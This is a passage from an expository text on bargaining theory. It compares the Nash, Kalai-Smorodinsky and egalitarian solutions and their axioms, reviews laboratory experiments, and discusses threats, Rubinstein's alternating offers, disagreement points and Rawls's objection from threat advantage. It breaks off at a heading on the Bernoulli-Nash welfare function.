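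The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also has a monotonicity problem. Lifting the cap on Ann's plan adds new agreements and keeps all the old ones, but the solution moves from (3.33, 2.67) to (5, 2), so Ben loses 0.67. The axiom allows this because Ann's best gain has changed, but Ben might have as strong a complaint as the second party in the example against Nash.

It can also be wasteful with more than two parties. Suppose Cleo joins Ann and Ben, there is no cap, and either plan is worth 6 to her. A coin toss gives Ann and Ben half of their best gains and gives Cleo all of hers. Equal fractions would require Cleo to throw away 3 units, which helps nobody. The Nash solution selects the coin toss and leaves her with 6. Nakamura describes a variant that avoids the waste by raising the smallest fraction first, then the next smallest, but a tiny change in the feasible set can make its chosen agreement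 change abruptly.

### The defence of independence

Suppose an arbitrator ranks all possible pairs of gains from best to worst and picks the highest-ranked pair available. Removing lower-ranked pairs cannot affect her choice, so she satisfies independence. An arbitrator who follows Kalai and Smorodinsky cannot be using such a ranking, because she chooses (5, 2) when there is no cap and (3.33, 2.67) when there is one, even though both pairs are available in both cases.

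Nakamura concludes that the criticism of independence fails when the aim is to find the best agreement by a given measure of social welfare. It succeeds when the rule should reflect the parties' bargaining power and so select the agreement they have a claim to.

Counting each party's best gain also raises a practical worry. The agreements that the cap rules out all give Ben less than 2, and he would have little reason to accept any of them. Yet allowing them again raises Ann's Kalai-Smorodinsky gain from 3.33 to 5. A negotiator therefore benefits under this rule from thinking up extreme proposals that are feasible but unlikely to be accepted, whereas Nash's solution changes only if one of those proposals has a larger product of gains.

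Rachmilevitch points out in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that, among the rules satisfying symmetry, scale invariance and weak Pareto optimality, only Nash's satisfies independence and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity. A rule that satisfies both independence and monotonicity must therefore violate at least one of the other three axioms.

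### Weakening independence

In a 2025 paper, Nakamura looks for common ground by restricting independence to certain cases. His weak axiom applies only if the parties' best gains are equal to one another in the larger problem and also in the smaller one. Combined with scale invariance, it applies when removing agreements lowers everyone's best gain by the same percentage or leaves them all unchanged. The cap on Ann's plan halves her best gain and doesn't affect Ben's, so the agreement can change without violating the weak axiom.

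Both rival solutions satisfy the weak axiom, and so do many rules between them. Nakamura derives one family of rules by adding two further conditions. Each rule in the family has its own range of weights and expresses each party's gain as a fraction of that party's best gain. It scores each agreement by the lowest weighted product of these fractions that any weights in the range produce, then picks the agreement with the highest score. If the range contains only equal weights, the rule is the Nash solution. If the range contains all possible weights, the lowest product always puts the full weight on the smaller fraction, so the rule makes that fraction as large as possible, which gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

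Suppose each party's weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. In the problem with the cap, Ben has the smaller fraction at every point between the two solutions, so the product is lowest when his weight is 0.6. The best agreement is then worth (4, 2.4), compared with (3.33, 2.67) for Kalai-Smorodinsky and (5, 2) for Nash. The range of weights determines how much protection the party with the smaller fraction receives. Someone has to choose this range because the axioms don't specify it.

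Other recent work changes independence to reach different rules. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) also starts from weak independence, which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions share. Combined with other conditions, weak independence leads to the relative utilitarian solution, which maximizes the sum of the parties' fractions. For Ann and Ben without the cap, the fractions add up to 1 everywhere on the line, so all the points tie. With the cap, the solution is (5, 2). *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) modifies independence to obtain rules that may return a wider set of acceptable agreements than Nash's.

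### Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten

All the rules that Nakamura derives from weak independence still satisfy scale invariance, which excludes any rule whose choice changes when one person's utilities are multiplied by a positive constant. If we remove the cap and multiply Ben's utilities by 10, his plan is worth 40 to him. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both still select the coin toss, now worth (5, 20).

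Kalai (1977) introduced the egalitarian solution in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. It gives both parties the largest possible equal gain. On Ann and Ben's original scale, this is the maximin agreement, with a 2/7 chance of Ann's plan. After the change of scale, the chance p of Ann's plan must satisfy 10p = 40(1 − p), so it rises to 4/5 and each party gains 8.

| Rule | Chance of Ann's plan originally | With a 50% cap | With Ben's utilities × 10 |
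|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Egalitarian | 2/7 | 2/7 | 4/5 |
| Utilitarian sum | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

When Ben has more at stake, the utilitarian sum switches to his plan, but the egalitarian solution gives his plan a lower probability because a small chance of it is now enough to match Ann's gain. So people who agree that Ben has more at stake can still disagree about whether this should help him.

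The egalitarian solution gives up scale invariance but satisfies both independence and a stronger form of monotonicity, under which adding any new agreements never makes anyone worse off. This strong monotonicity almost determines the solution. Suppose the largest equal gains are (t, t). If the parties can throw utility away, the feasible set contains the square of points where each gains between 0 and t. In that square, symmetry and weak Pareto optimality select (t, t). Enlarging the square to the full feasible set must not make either party worse off, so each gets at least t. If (t, t) is Pareto optimal, it is the only feasible point that gives both parties at least t.

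Anyone who insists that new options should never harm either party therefore has to compare one person's gain with another's. Kalai's proportional solutions keep the parties' gains in whatever fixed ratio is chosen, such as 2 to 1. The egalitarian solution is the case where the ratio is 1 to 1.

### When to ignore comparisons between people

If the parties' choices between gambles are the only evidence, there is no reason for a rule to depend on the factor of 10. Scale invariance also prevents Ben from improving his position by claiming that he feels everything ten times as strongly as Ann does, which no one could check.

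Economists also have a more practical reason to like the condition. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, point out that it lets a model of wage bargaining describe the same agreement in wages, working hours or utility. Under a rule that depends on scale, the results could change drastically with the measure.

But sometimes we know more about people's interests than we can learn from their choices between gambles. Suppose Ann's plan would cure her mild headache and Ben's would save his sight. Each prefers their own plan and gets nothing from the other's, so a scale-invariant and symmetric rule gives each plan an equal chance. Nydegger and Owen remark that a dollar might mean much more to a destitute person than a million dollars to a billionaire, and that scale invariance prevents a solution from taking this into account.

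The coin toss could still be right as a prediction, since needing the agreement more doesn't give Ben more leverage if he has no way to put pressure on Ann. But it would be absurd advice to a doctor with one dose to give. Nakamura similarly argues that an arbitrator who wants to reflect bargaining power has reason to keep scale invariance and weaken independence, while one who is maximizing a measure of welfare has reason to keep independence and weaken scale invariance. He shows that full independence also leads to a broad family of solutions if one replaces scale invariance with a milder condition, that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number leaves the agreement unchanged. This family includes the Nash solution, the egalitarian solution and the utilitarian sum.

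### What people agree to in the laboratory

Nydegger and Owen tested the axioms on 60 male undergraduates, who bargained in pairs. Ten pairs had to divide a dollar, and all ten split it equally. Another ten pairs divided a dollar under the rule that one player could receive at most 60 cents. All ten again chose 50 cents each, as independence requires. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead predicts 37.5 cents for the capped player and 62.5 cents for the other, in proportion to their best possible gains of 60 and 100 cents.

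The remaining ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one person and 1 cent each to the other. If utility is proportional to money, this problem differs from the first only in the scales of utility, so the Nash solution gives each person 30 chips, worth 60 and 30 cents. All ten pairs instead violated scale invariance by giving 20 chips to the first person and 40 to the second, so that each got 40 cents.

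These results support independence less than they appear to, because one simple habit, giving both people the same amount of money, accounts for all thirty agreements. Equal division satisfies independence, but so does the egalitarian solution, and the experiment gives no reason to think that anyone was maximizing the Nash product.

The experiment also relied on treating money as utility. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each player had a personal prize, and 40% of the tickets gave a 40% chance of winning it. If winning has utility 1 and not winning has utility 0, a player's utility equals their share of the tickets, whatever the size of the prize or the player's attitude to risk. Changing a prize therefore only rescales that player's utility.

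The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals. Some knew both prizes, and others knew only their own. The Nash solution gives each player half of the tickets in every game. Equalizing expected winnings would also split the tickets evenly when the prizes are equal, but with prizes of $1.25 and $3.75 it would give 75% of the tickets to the player with the $1.25 prize and 25% to the other.

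| Prizes | Limit on player 2's tickets | Player 1's average lead, both prizes known | Player 1's average lead, only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When players knew only their own prize, the average result was close to Nash's prediction in all four games. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got substantially more tickets. The results are also evidence against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which would give player 1 a lead of 25 percentage points when player 2 can get at most 60% of the tickets. With equal prizes, player 1's lead was nowhere near that large.

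Nash's model leaves out a player's knowledge of the other's prize. In both conditions, the players knew how each division of the tickets affected both players' chances of winning, and the utilities represent only those chances. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, saw the effects of such knowledge as a challenge to the common assumption in game theory that a game's formal structure contains everything relevant to rational play. They designed their own experiment to separate the effects of what each bargainer knew.

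In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) used chips again to test whether scale invariance still holds when people cannot compare their prizes. Sometimes a chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. When both players knew this, 37 of the 41 agreements that wasted nothing fell between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money, inclusive. When the players knew only the value of their own chips, they mostly divided the chips equally.

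In the new games, the first player had to give up two chips for the second to gain one. The first player could have up to 150 chips and the second up to 75, and both could see these limits. The Nash solution gives them 75 and 37.5, a lead of 37.5 for the first player. Among players who didn't know the value of each other's chips, the average lead ranged from 2 to about 7, and most pairs took 50 chips each. Players equalized whatever both of them could see, so the earlier success of the Nash solution under limited information seems to have had little to do with scale invariance.

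However, they did not insist on equality when it would have wasted tickets. In another of Roth and Malouf's games, one player could have at most 60% of the tickets and the other at most 30%, and neither limit depended on what the other player took. Exact equality would have meant 30% each, with another 30% wasted. Seventeen of the 19 pairs chose 60% and 30%, and only one pair chose exact equality.

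### A larger test in Paris and Tokyo

Navarro and Veszteg ran a broader experiment with 210 participants, nearly all of them students, in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money, and could chat and exchange offers freely. Across twelve versions of the problem, the experimenters varied how many eggs each person's hens laid, how many hens each person would keep if talks failed, and whether a heavy tax applied above some level of income.

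When the positions were identical, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally. When one person's hens laid twice as many eggs, most agreements gave that person 50 hens and the other 100, which equalized the money and violated scale invariance. Taxes on incomes above the level people usually agreed on made little difference, in line with independence. Taxes that put the usual agreement out of reach reduced the taxed person's earnings, in line with monotonicity. Both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions predicted the agreements poorly.

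On average, a rule called deal-me-out gave the closest predictions. It divides the money equally unless one person would do better without a deal, in which case that person gets exactly their no-deal payoff and the other gets the rest. But some people agreed to less than their no-deal payoff. This happened in about half of the agreements in one version, where one person could get 180 units without a deal and an equal division gave each person 100.

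This last finding complicates the case against scale invariance. People who give up money for equality evidently care about more than their own earnings, so their earnings are not their utilities. If their true utilities include a dislike of inequality, doubling the eggs from one person's hens does more than rescale their utilities, so scale invariance doesn't require the division of hens to stay the same. Navarro and Veszteg suggest trying such utility functions as a next step.

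The reply preserves the axiom but makes the Nash solution harder to use for prediction, because one would need to know how each party feels about the other's payoff. A rule fitted to such feelings after the event explains very little. The evidence on the rival solutions is also mixed. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. None of these experiments can show which agreement is fair, and Nydegger and Owen stressed that their subjects' behaviour does not undermine the logic of an axiom.

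### The solutions compared

The table applies to two parties who can throw utility away. "Limited monotonicity" is the Kalai-Smorodinsky axiom, which holds the other party's best gain fixed. "Full monotonicity" means that adding possible agreements never hurts either party. "Weak form" means weak Pareto optimality, the version Nash used.

| Solution | Pareto optimality | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence | Limited monotonicity | Full monotonicity |
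|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Relative utilitarian | Yes | Yes, with ties | Yes | No | No | No |
| Egalitarian | Weak form | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deal-me-out | Weak form | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | Yes, with ties | No | Yes | No | No |

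## The disagreement point, threats and alternating offers

Suppose Ann could get 2 if she and Ben fail to agree. The possible agreements stay the same, but Ann's gain is now 10p − 2, where p is the probability that her plan is chosen. The product of gains, (10p − 2) × 4(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.6, so the agreement moves from (5, 2) to (6, 1.6).

Ann would have accepted (5, 2), since 5 is more than the 2 she gets without a deal. The solution therefore gives her more than she needs to agree. Each extra unit that she could get without a deal raises her utility from the deal by 0.5 and lowers Ben's by 0.2.

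She also benefits if Ben's prospects get worse. If no deal would leave her at 0 and Ben at −1, the agreement is (6.25, 1.5). In general, if the disagreement point is (x, y), Ann's utility at the solution is

5 + x/2 − 5y/4

as long as this lies between 0 and 10 and neither party does worse than with no deal.

The main rivals to Nash's rule, except the utilitarian sum, also depend on gains over the disagreement point. When Ann can get 2 without a deal, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (6, 1.6), the same as Nash's, and the egalitarian solution moves from (2.86, 2.86) to (4.29, 2.29).

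### Choosing threats

If a worse outcome for Ben helps Ann, she has a reason to threaten him. Nash extended his theory to cover such threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his model, each party first commits to a threat, meaning what it will do if talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there to the Nash solution.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each harm the other if they don't reach a deal. Whoever does so loses 1 unit of utility, and the victim loses 2.

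| Threats | Disagreement point | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (5, 2) |
| Only Ann's | (−1, −2) | (7, 1.2) |
| Only Ben's | (−2, −1) | (5.25, 1.9) |
| Both | (−3, −3) | (7.25, 1.1) |

Ann does better by making her threat, whatever Ben does. Ben does worse by making his, even though the numbers in the two threats are the same. The difference comes from the slope of the frontier, along which Ann loses 2.5 units for each unit Ben gains. If Ben carried out his threat, he would lose the equivalent of 2.5 of Ann's units and she would lose only 2. If Ann carried out hers, she would lose the equivalent of 0.4 of Ben's units and he would lose 2. So only Ann threatens, and the agreement is (7, 1.2). This comparison doesn't require a common scale of welfare, because the Nash solution is scale-invariant.

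All possible agreements lie on one line, so whatever helps Ann at the threat stage hurts Ben. The choice of threats is therefore a game of pure conflict. As a result, the threat game always has an equilibrium, and all its equilibria lead to the same agreement, as Nash showed (reported in Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*). The parties may need to randomize between threats to reach it.

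Ann gains 2 units from her threat, even though nobody carries out a threat in this model. She gains them only if she can commit to the threat in advance. If she harmed Ben after talks had failed, she would lose 1 unit and gain nothing, so he has no reason to believe her unless she has made it impossible for herself to back down. Binmore and colleagues stress this condition and cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed in 1960 how difficult such commitments are in practice. If neither Ann nor Ben can make one, the disagreement point stays at (0, 0).

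### Demands made at the same time

The axioms describe the agreement but not the bargaining, so they don't explain why two selfish people would settle on the largest product of their utility gains. Economists before Nash mostly thought that the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability", and even von Neumann and Morgenstern left it to psychology. Nash wanted to support the axioms by also modelling bargaining as a game with definite moves and checking whether players who care only about their own utility reach the point that the axioms select. Economists now call this the Nash program.

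Nash's own procedure was a single round of demands. Ann and Ben each name a utility at the same time, and neither can back down. If both demands are feasible together, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, each gets their disagreement utility.

This game has too many equilibria. If Ann demands 9, Ben's best reply is to demand 0.4, which is all that remains, and Ann's best reply to 0.4 is 9. Every other point on the line where both gain is also an equilibrium. Nash removed the ambiguity by supposing that the parties are slightly unsure where the frontier lies. A slightly larger demand then brings more if it succeeds but is also more likely to be incompatible with the other party's demand.

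With the disagreement point at (0, 0), Ann chooses her demand a to maximize a × q, where q is the probability that both demands can be met. Ben likewise maximizes b × q. At Ann's best choice, raising her demand by 1% lowers q by 1%, because otherwise she would ask for more or less. The same holds for Ben, so a 1% increase in either demand has the same effect on q. This is the balance of percentages found where the product a × b is largest. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches (5, 2).

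The argument relies on demands that nobody can revise, which is unusual. Most negotiators who hear that their demands are incompatible make another offer.

### Zeuthen's concession rule

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had described a more gradual process in 1930. The earlier argument about the 100 dollars follows his rule, in that Dan would give way to Cora because she would accept a greater risk of failure.

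Suppose Ann's proposal would give her A and Ben b, while Ben's would give her a and him B. If she stands firm, she gets A unless the talks fail, in which case she gets 0. If she accepts his proposal, she gets a for certain. So she should stand firm if the risk of failure is below (A − a)/A. Ben's limit is (B − b)/B. Under Zeuthen's rule, the person with the lower limit makes the next concession, which must be large enough to make the other person's limit the lower one.

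| Chance of Ann's plan that Ann proposes | Chance of Ann's plan that Ben proposes | Ann's limit | Ben's limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 62.5% | 71.4% | Ann |
| 65% | 30% | 53.8% | 50.0% | Ben |
| 65% | 40% | 38.5% | 41.7% | Ann |
| 55% | 40% | 27.3% | 25.0% | Ben |

If they continue in this way, they meet at 50%, the Nash solution. Ann's limit is lower than Ben's exactly when a/A is greater than b/B, or equivalently when aB is greater than Ab. The product of gains is aB under Ben's proposal and Ab under Ann's. The person whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes, so the proposals' products keep rising until neither can rise further.

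Zeuthen's rule is plausible, but self-interest alone doesn't imply it. Suppose Ann and Ben each decide once, at the same time, whether to hold out or concede. Ann should concede if she is sure Ben will hold out, and hold out if she is sure he will concede. There are therefore two equilibria in which one person concedes and the other holds out, and a third in which both randomize. As Binmore and colleagues explain, John Harsanyi had to add principles of rationality to single out the equilibrium in which the person with the lower limit concedes.

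The economist Rasmusen gives a more direct account of a similar idea. In his model, being tougher brings a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. Whoever has the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which leads to an equal split.

### Alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied a procedure without binding commitments. In a version for Ann and Ben, Ann proposes a probability for her plan, and Ben's plan gets the remaining probability. Ben can accept, which ends the game, or refuse and make his own proposal one round later. They keep taking turns until one of them accepts. A utility that arrives one round later is worth only d times as much now, where d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a patient person.

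Suppose Ann announces that she will refuse anything below a 90% chance of her plan. If Ben believed her, he would have to give in. Threats like this could make almost any division an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. But suppose Ben offers 89%. If Ann refuses and gets 90% in the next round, that is worth only 81% to her now when d is 0.9. She should accept, so her announcement was a bluff. Rubinstein excluded such bluffs by looking for strategies that remain best replies from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. Such strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

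Let x be the chance that a proposer secures for their own plan. If Ben refuses Ann's offer, he becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth dx now. Ann therefore offers him exactly dx and keeps 1 − dx. Since she is a proposer as well, 1 − dx must equal x, which gives

x = 1/(1 + d)

With d = 0.9, Ann gets 0.526 and Ben 0.474. With d = 0.99, she gets 0.5025, so the advantage of going first almost disappears. They agree in the first round, so no delay occurs, but the threat of delay still affects the split.

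This calculation assumes that all proposers get the same x. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that they must. Let M be the most that a proposer could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the least.

1. By refusing, the other person gets at most M one round later, worth dM now, and so accepts any offer above dM. The proposer can therefore get at least 1 − dM, so m ≥ 1 − dM.
2. By refusing, the other person can also be sure of at least dm. That leaves the proposer at most 1 − dm, so M ≤ 1 − dm.
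3. Combining these gives M ≤ 1 − d(1 − dM), which simplifies to M ≤ 1/(1 + d). The same substitution for m gives m ≥ 1/(1 + d).
4. Since m cannot exceed M, both equal 1/(1 + d).

The link with Nash is that Ann's proposal and Ben's give the same product of utilities. With d = 0.9, Ann's proposal gives utilities of about (5.26, 1.89) and Ben's gives (4.74, 2.11), and the product is 9.97 in both cases. The products are equal because each person's utility under the other's proposal is d times their utility under their own. Either product is therefore d × (Ann's utility when she proposes) × (Ben's utility when he proposes).

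Two points on the frontier with the same product lie on opposite sides of the point with the largest product. As d approaches 1, the two proposals converge, and they can meet only at the Nash solution. The reasoning also works for curved frontiers, provided each value of d yields a single equilibrium.

The more patient party does better. Suppose Ann discounts the future at 5% a year and Ben at 10%, and offers follow one another very quickly. Ann's plan then gets a chance of 10/(5 + 10), or 2/3. This is the weighted Nash solution with α = 2/3, so the model gives one way to find the weights without first looking at the agreement.

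However, the result depends on the kind of cost that delay imposes. If each round instead costs each person a fixed amount, the first proposer gets everything when their cost is lower than the other person's, but only an amount equal to the other person's cost when theirs is higher. A tiny difference in costs can therefore shift almost the whole prize from one person to the other. If the costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and some of them involve wasteful delay even though both people are rational and fully informed.

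Other changes to the model also remove its unique equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues show that if people divide a dollar in whole cents and d is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. They think this seldom matters, since the unit of money is usually small compared with the loss from one more round. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, proved that bargaining between two people can have many equilibria if their payoffs during each round of disagreement depend on a further game between them. With three people taking turns, Shaked showed that any division can be an equilibrium whenever d is at least 1/2. The case for Nash's rule as the result of selfish bargaining is therefore much stronger for two parties than for many.

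### Which payoffs belong in the disagreement point

"No agreement" can mean several things. A worker and a firm might keep arguing during a strike, an outside event might end the talks, or the worker might take another job. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, used alternating offers to work out which of these matters. They compared a model in which people want to settle because they dislike delay with one in which they fear the talks might break down. Both lead to the Nash solution as these pressures become very small, but with different utilities and different disagreement points.

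In the breakdown model, Cora and Dan don't mind delay, but each refusal carries a 10% chance that the talks end and they get none of the 100 dollars. The calculation is the same as before with 0.9 in place of d, except that Dan's utility is the square root of his money. Cora gets 70.11 dollars if she makes the first offer and 63.10 if Dan does. With a 1% chance of breakdown, she gets 67.00 or 66.33. As this chance approaches zero, both amounts approach 66.67, her share in the Nash solution for the utilities that describe how she and Dan choose between gambles.

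Now suppose there is no risk of breakdown, and Dan and Cora want to settle only because they prefer to get the money sooner. Dan's attitude to gambles then doesn't affect the outcome. If they both value a dollar in the next round at d dollars now, they split the money almost equally. So we need to know why people want to settle before we can say which utilities to multiply.

The disagreement point also depends on why the parties want to settle. If they want to avoid a breakdown in talks, it is what they would get after a breakdown, and if they want to avoid delay, it is what they get while the dispute continues.

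Suppose a worker and a firm together earn 100 dollars a day and bargain over how to divide it. They are equally patient, and their utilities equal the money they receive. If the worker can earn 40 dollars a day from temporary work during a strike, the disagreement point is (40, 0). They split the remaining 60 equally, so the worker gets 70. If there is no temporary work but the worker could leave for good and take another job at 40 dollars a day, that job is an outside option. It has no effect, because the firm knows that a worker who can expect 50 by staying won't leave for 40.

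| Value of the worker's alternative | Worker's pay if it is income during the dispute | Worker's pay if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

An outside option of 60 does matter, because the worker would rather leave than stay for 50. The firm must pay 60 to keep the worker but has no reason to pay more. If both sides could get more elsewhere than the Nash solution gives them, they will not reach an agreement.

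In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues observe that economists who model wage negotiations commonly ignore timing and put the outside option in the disagreement point. In the example, this mistake would give a wage of 70 dollars instead of the 50 that follows from the theory. The same distinction applies to the 2 units that Ann can get on her own. If she receives them while she and Ben argue, the agreement is (6, 1.6), but it stays at (5, 2) if she can have them only by walking away for good.

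Delay and breakdown can also occur together. Suppose Ann discounts at 5% a year and Ben at 15%. If delay is the only cost, Ann's weight is 3/4 and Ben's is 1/4. A 5% yearly risk of breakdown adds to both discount rates, raising them to 10% and 20%, and the weights become 2/3 and 1/3. As the risk of breakdown grows relative to the discount rates, the weights approach equality and the disagreement point approaches the breakdown payoffs.

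The result about outside options depends on small details of the procedure. In the model above, people can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to keep them. Shaked considered what happens if they can leave after the other side refuses their offer, as when someone makes a final offer by telephone and can then hang up. This version has several equilibria, and in some the threat to leave is credible.

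### The objection from threat advantage

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed using bargaining theory to settle a moral question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to ethics, in a lecture he gave in 1954. Braithwaite (1955) imagined two neighbours, a classical pianist called Luke and a jazz trumpeter called Matthew, who can hear each other play. Each would like to play without the other. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa later gave the four outcomes these utilities:

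| Who plays | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew | 4 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |

Luke and Matthew can share the evenings, with only one playing each time. In Nash's threat game, Matthew's best threat is to play every evening, and Luke's best reply is to threaten the same, so the disagreement point is (1, 2). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* gives the Nash solution for this point, in which Luke plays on 1/14 of the evenings and Matthew on 13/14. If the disagreement point were silence, at (2, 1), Luke would play on about 31% of the evenings.

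Braithwaite used his own method and gave Luke 17 evenings for every 26 of Matthew's. Rawls replied in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that Matthew gets more because he prefers noise to silence and Luke prefers the opposite, which gives Matthew the stronger threat. Rawls denied that a division based on threat advantage could count as a conception of justice.

The objection also applies to the Nash solution, and one can set it out in four steps:

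1. Under the Nash solution, a party gets more if it would do better without a deal, or if the other party would do worse.
2. How people would do without a deal often depends on their wealth and strength, and on how much harm they can do to each other.
3. These advantages do not by themselves entitle anyone to a larger share.
4. The Nash solution therefore often gives people larger shares than they are entitled to, so it is not in general a rule of fairness.

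The formula for Ann's utility illustrates the first premise. The second premise is an empirical claim that is true of many negotiations. *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, a 1970 book by the economist Amartya Sen, describes unemployed workers who accept terrible wages because they might starve without a contract. Suppose failing to agree would be as bad for a worker as losing 60 dollars a day, while the firm would earn nothing. The Nash solution then gives the worker 20 of 100 dollars and the firm 80. The worker's desperation lowers the wage, although most people would consider it a reason for a higher wage.

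The third premise is moral. Rawls defended it in his later book *Justice as Fairness*, where he held that the conditions for a fair agreement between free and equal people must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). Someone who inherits land can wait longer than someone who inherits nothing, and an agreement between them will reflect this even if each bargains honestly.

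Some advantages at the disagreement point seem easier to defend than others. If Ann can get 2 on her own because she worked for it, many people would think it wrong to leave her with less than 2. That supports a lower limit on her share, much like an outside option, but it doesn't explain why her advantage should raise her share from 5 to 6. Gains from a threat to harm Ben are even harder to defend, because Ann would be profiting from her willingness to make him worse off.

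In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) raised a further problem about the information in bargaining models when he discussed how families divide food, medical care and work. He thought these models showed the mix of cooperation and conflict in a household better than other economic models did. But they leave out how people perceive their own interests and contributions. A woman who has learned to think only of her family's welfare may not object when she gets less to eat, and may see the arrangement as legitimate. The bargain can then be unequal without anybody making a threat, and her stated preferences won't reveal how badly she is doing.

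### A fair baseline or a prediction

Some defenders of the Nash solution accept the objection and change the disagreement point. An arbitrator can choose a baseline on moral grounds, such as what each person would have if nobody harmed anyone, and measure gains from there rather than from what would really happen if talks failed. With silence as the baseline, Matthew no longer benefits from his tolerance of noise. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which builds a moral theory on bargaining, similarly does not let the parties start from advantages they gained by making others worse off. Gauthier's bargaining rule differs from Nash's, however, and agrees with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for two people.

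This reply blocks the second premise, because the disagreement point no longer reflects power. But much of the moral argument is then about the baseline, which Nash's axioms do not supply. Silence and taking turns are both natural baselines for the musicians, and the arbitrator's choice between them matters. If she starts from alternate evenings, at (5.5, 6.5), no other way of sharing the evenings is better for both, so the Nash solution leaves them there. The same choice arises in setting the zero point of a welfare function and in proposals for AI systems. One such proposal uses the expected result of letting a randomly chosen person decide.

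A fair baseline can also produce an agreement that somebody will refuse. Suppose an arbitrator divides 100 dollars equally between a worker and a firm because she thinks the fair baseline is (0, 0). If the worker can get 60 elsewhere, the worker will leave unless the arbitrator has the power to impose her decision. Changing the real disagreement point avoids this problem. Unemployment benefits, for example, change the bargain by improving what workers get without a contract.

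A more radical reply is to reject the third premise. On a view of morality that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, moral rules are terms of cooperation that benefit everyone who follows them. If so, the terms have to reflect what people could get without them, because otherwise the stronger parties would have no reason to comply. But people with nothing to offer and no way to do harm would then have very little claim on anyone. Those who think such people are owed as much as anyone else will reject this view of morality rather than the premise.

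The other main reply is that the Nash solution is meant to predict what rational bargainers will do, not to identify a fair agreement. Binmore and colleagues take this view, and explicitly leave aside what a just agreement would be and how a reasonable arbitrator would settle a dispute. The objection then does not apply, because a good prediction should take account of power wherever it affects the result, and Sen's starving workers may well accept 20 dollars.

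But someone who defends the solution as only a prediction can't also cite it to show that 20 dollars is a fair wage, and has to account for its poor predictions in several of the laboratory experiments. Recommending the solution requires a defence of the disagreement point as well as of maximizing the product of gains.

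## The Bernoulli-Nash social welfare function and its axioms

Suppose n people have utilities u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ in some state of society, each measured from a zero point and none of them negative. The Bernoulli-Nash social welfare function gives that state the value

u₁ × u₂ × ... × uₙ

and ranks states from the largest value to the smallest. When all utilities are positive, two other formulas produce the same ranking. One is the sum of logarithms, ln u₁ + ln u₂ + ... + ln uₙ. The other is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product. The geometric mean is the utility that everyone would need to have in an equal state that is exactly as good. For example, the utilities (7, 6, 3) have a product of 126 and a geometric mean of about 5.01, so the function ranks this state equally with one in which all three people have 5.01.

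The weighted version raises each utility to a power before multiplying, as the weighted Nash solution does with gains.

If one person has utility 0, the product is 0, however well off everybody else is. In an example of Moulin's, five people share an office and must choose one of six music programs. The first and fifth people each have utility 0 when they dislike the music, and no program pleases both of them. All six products are 0, so the function ranks the programs equally, although some please three people and others only two. Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that utilities are positive.

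### Where the name comes from

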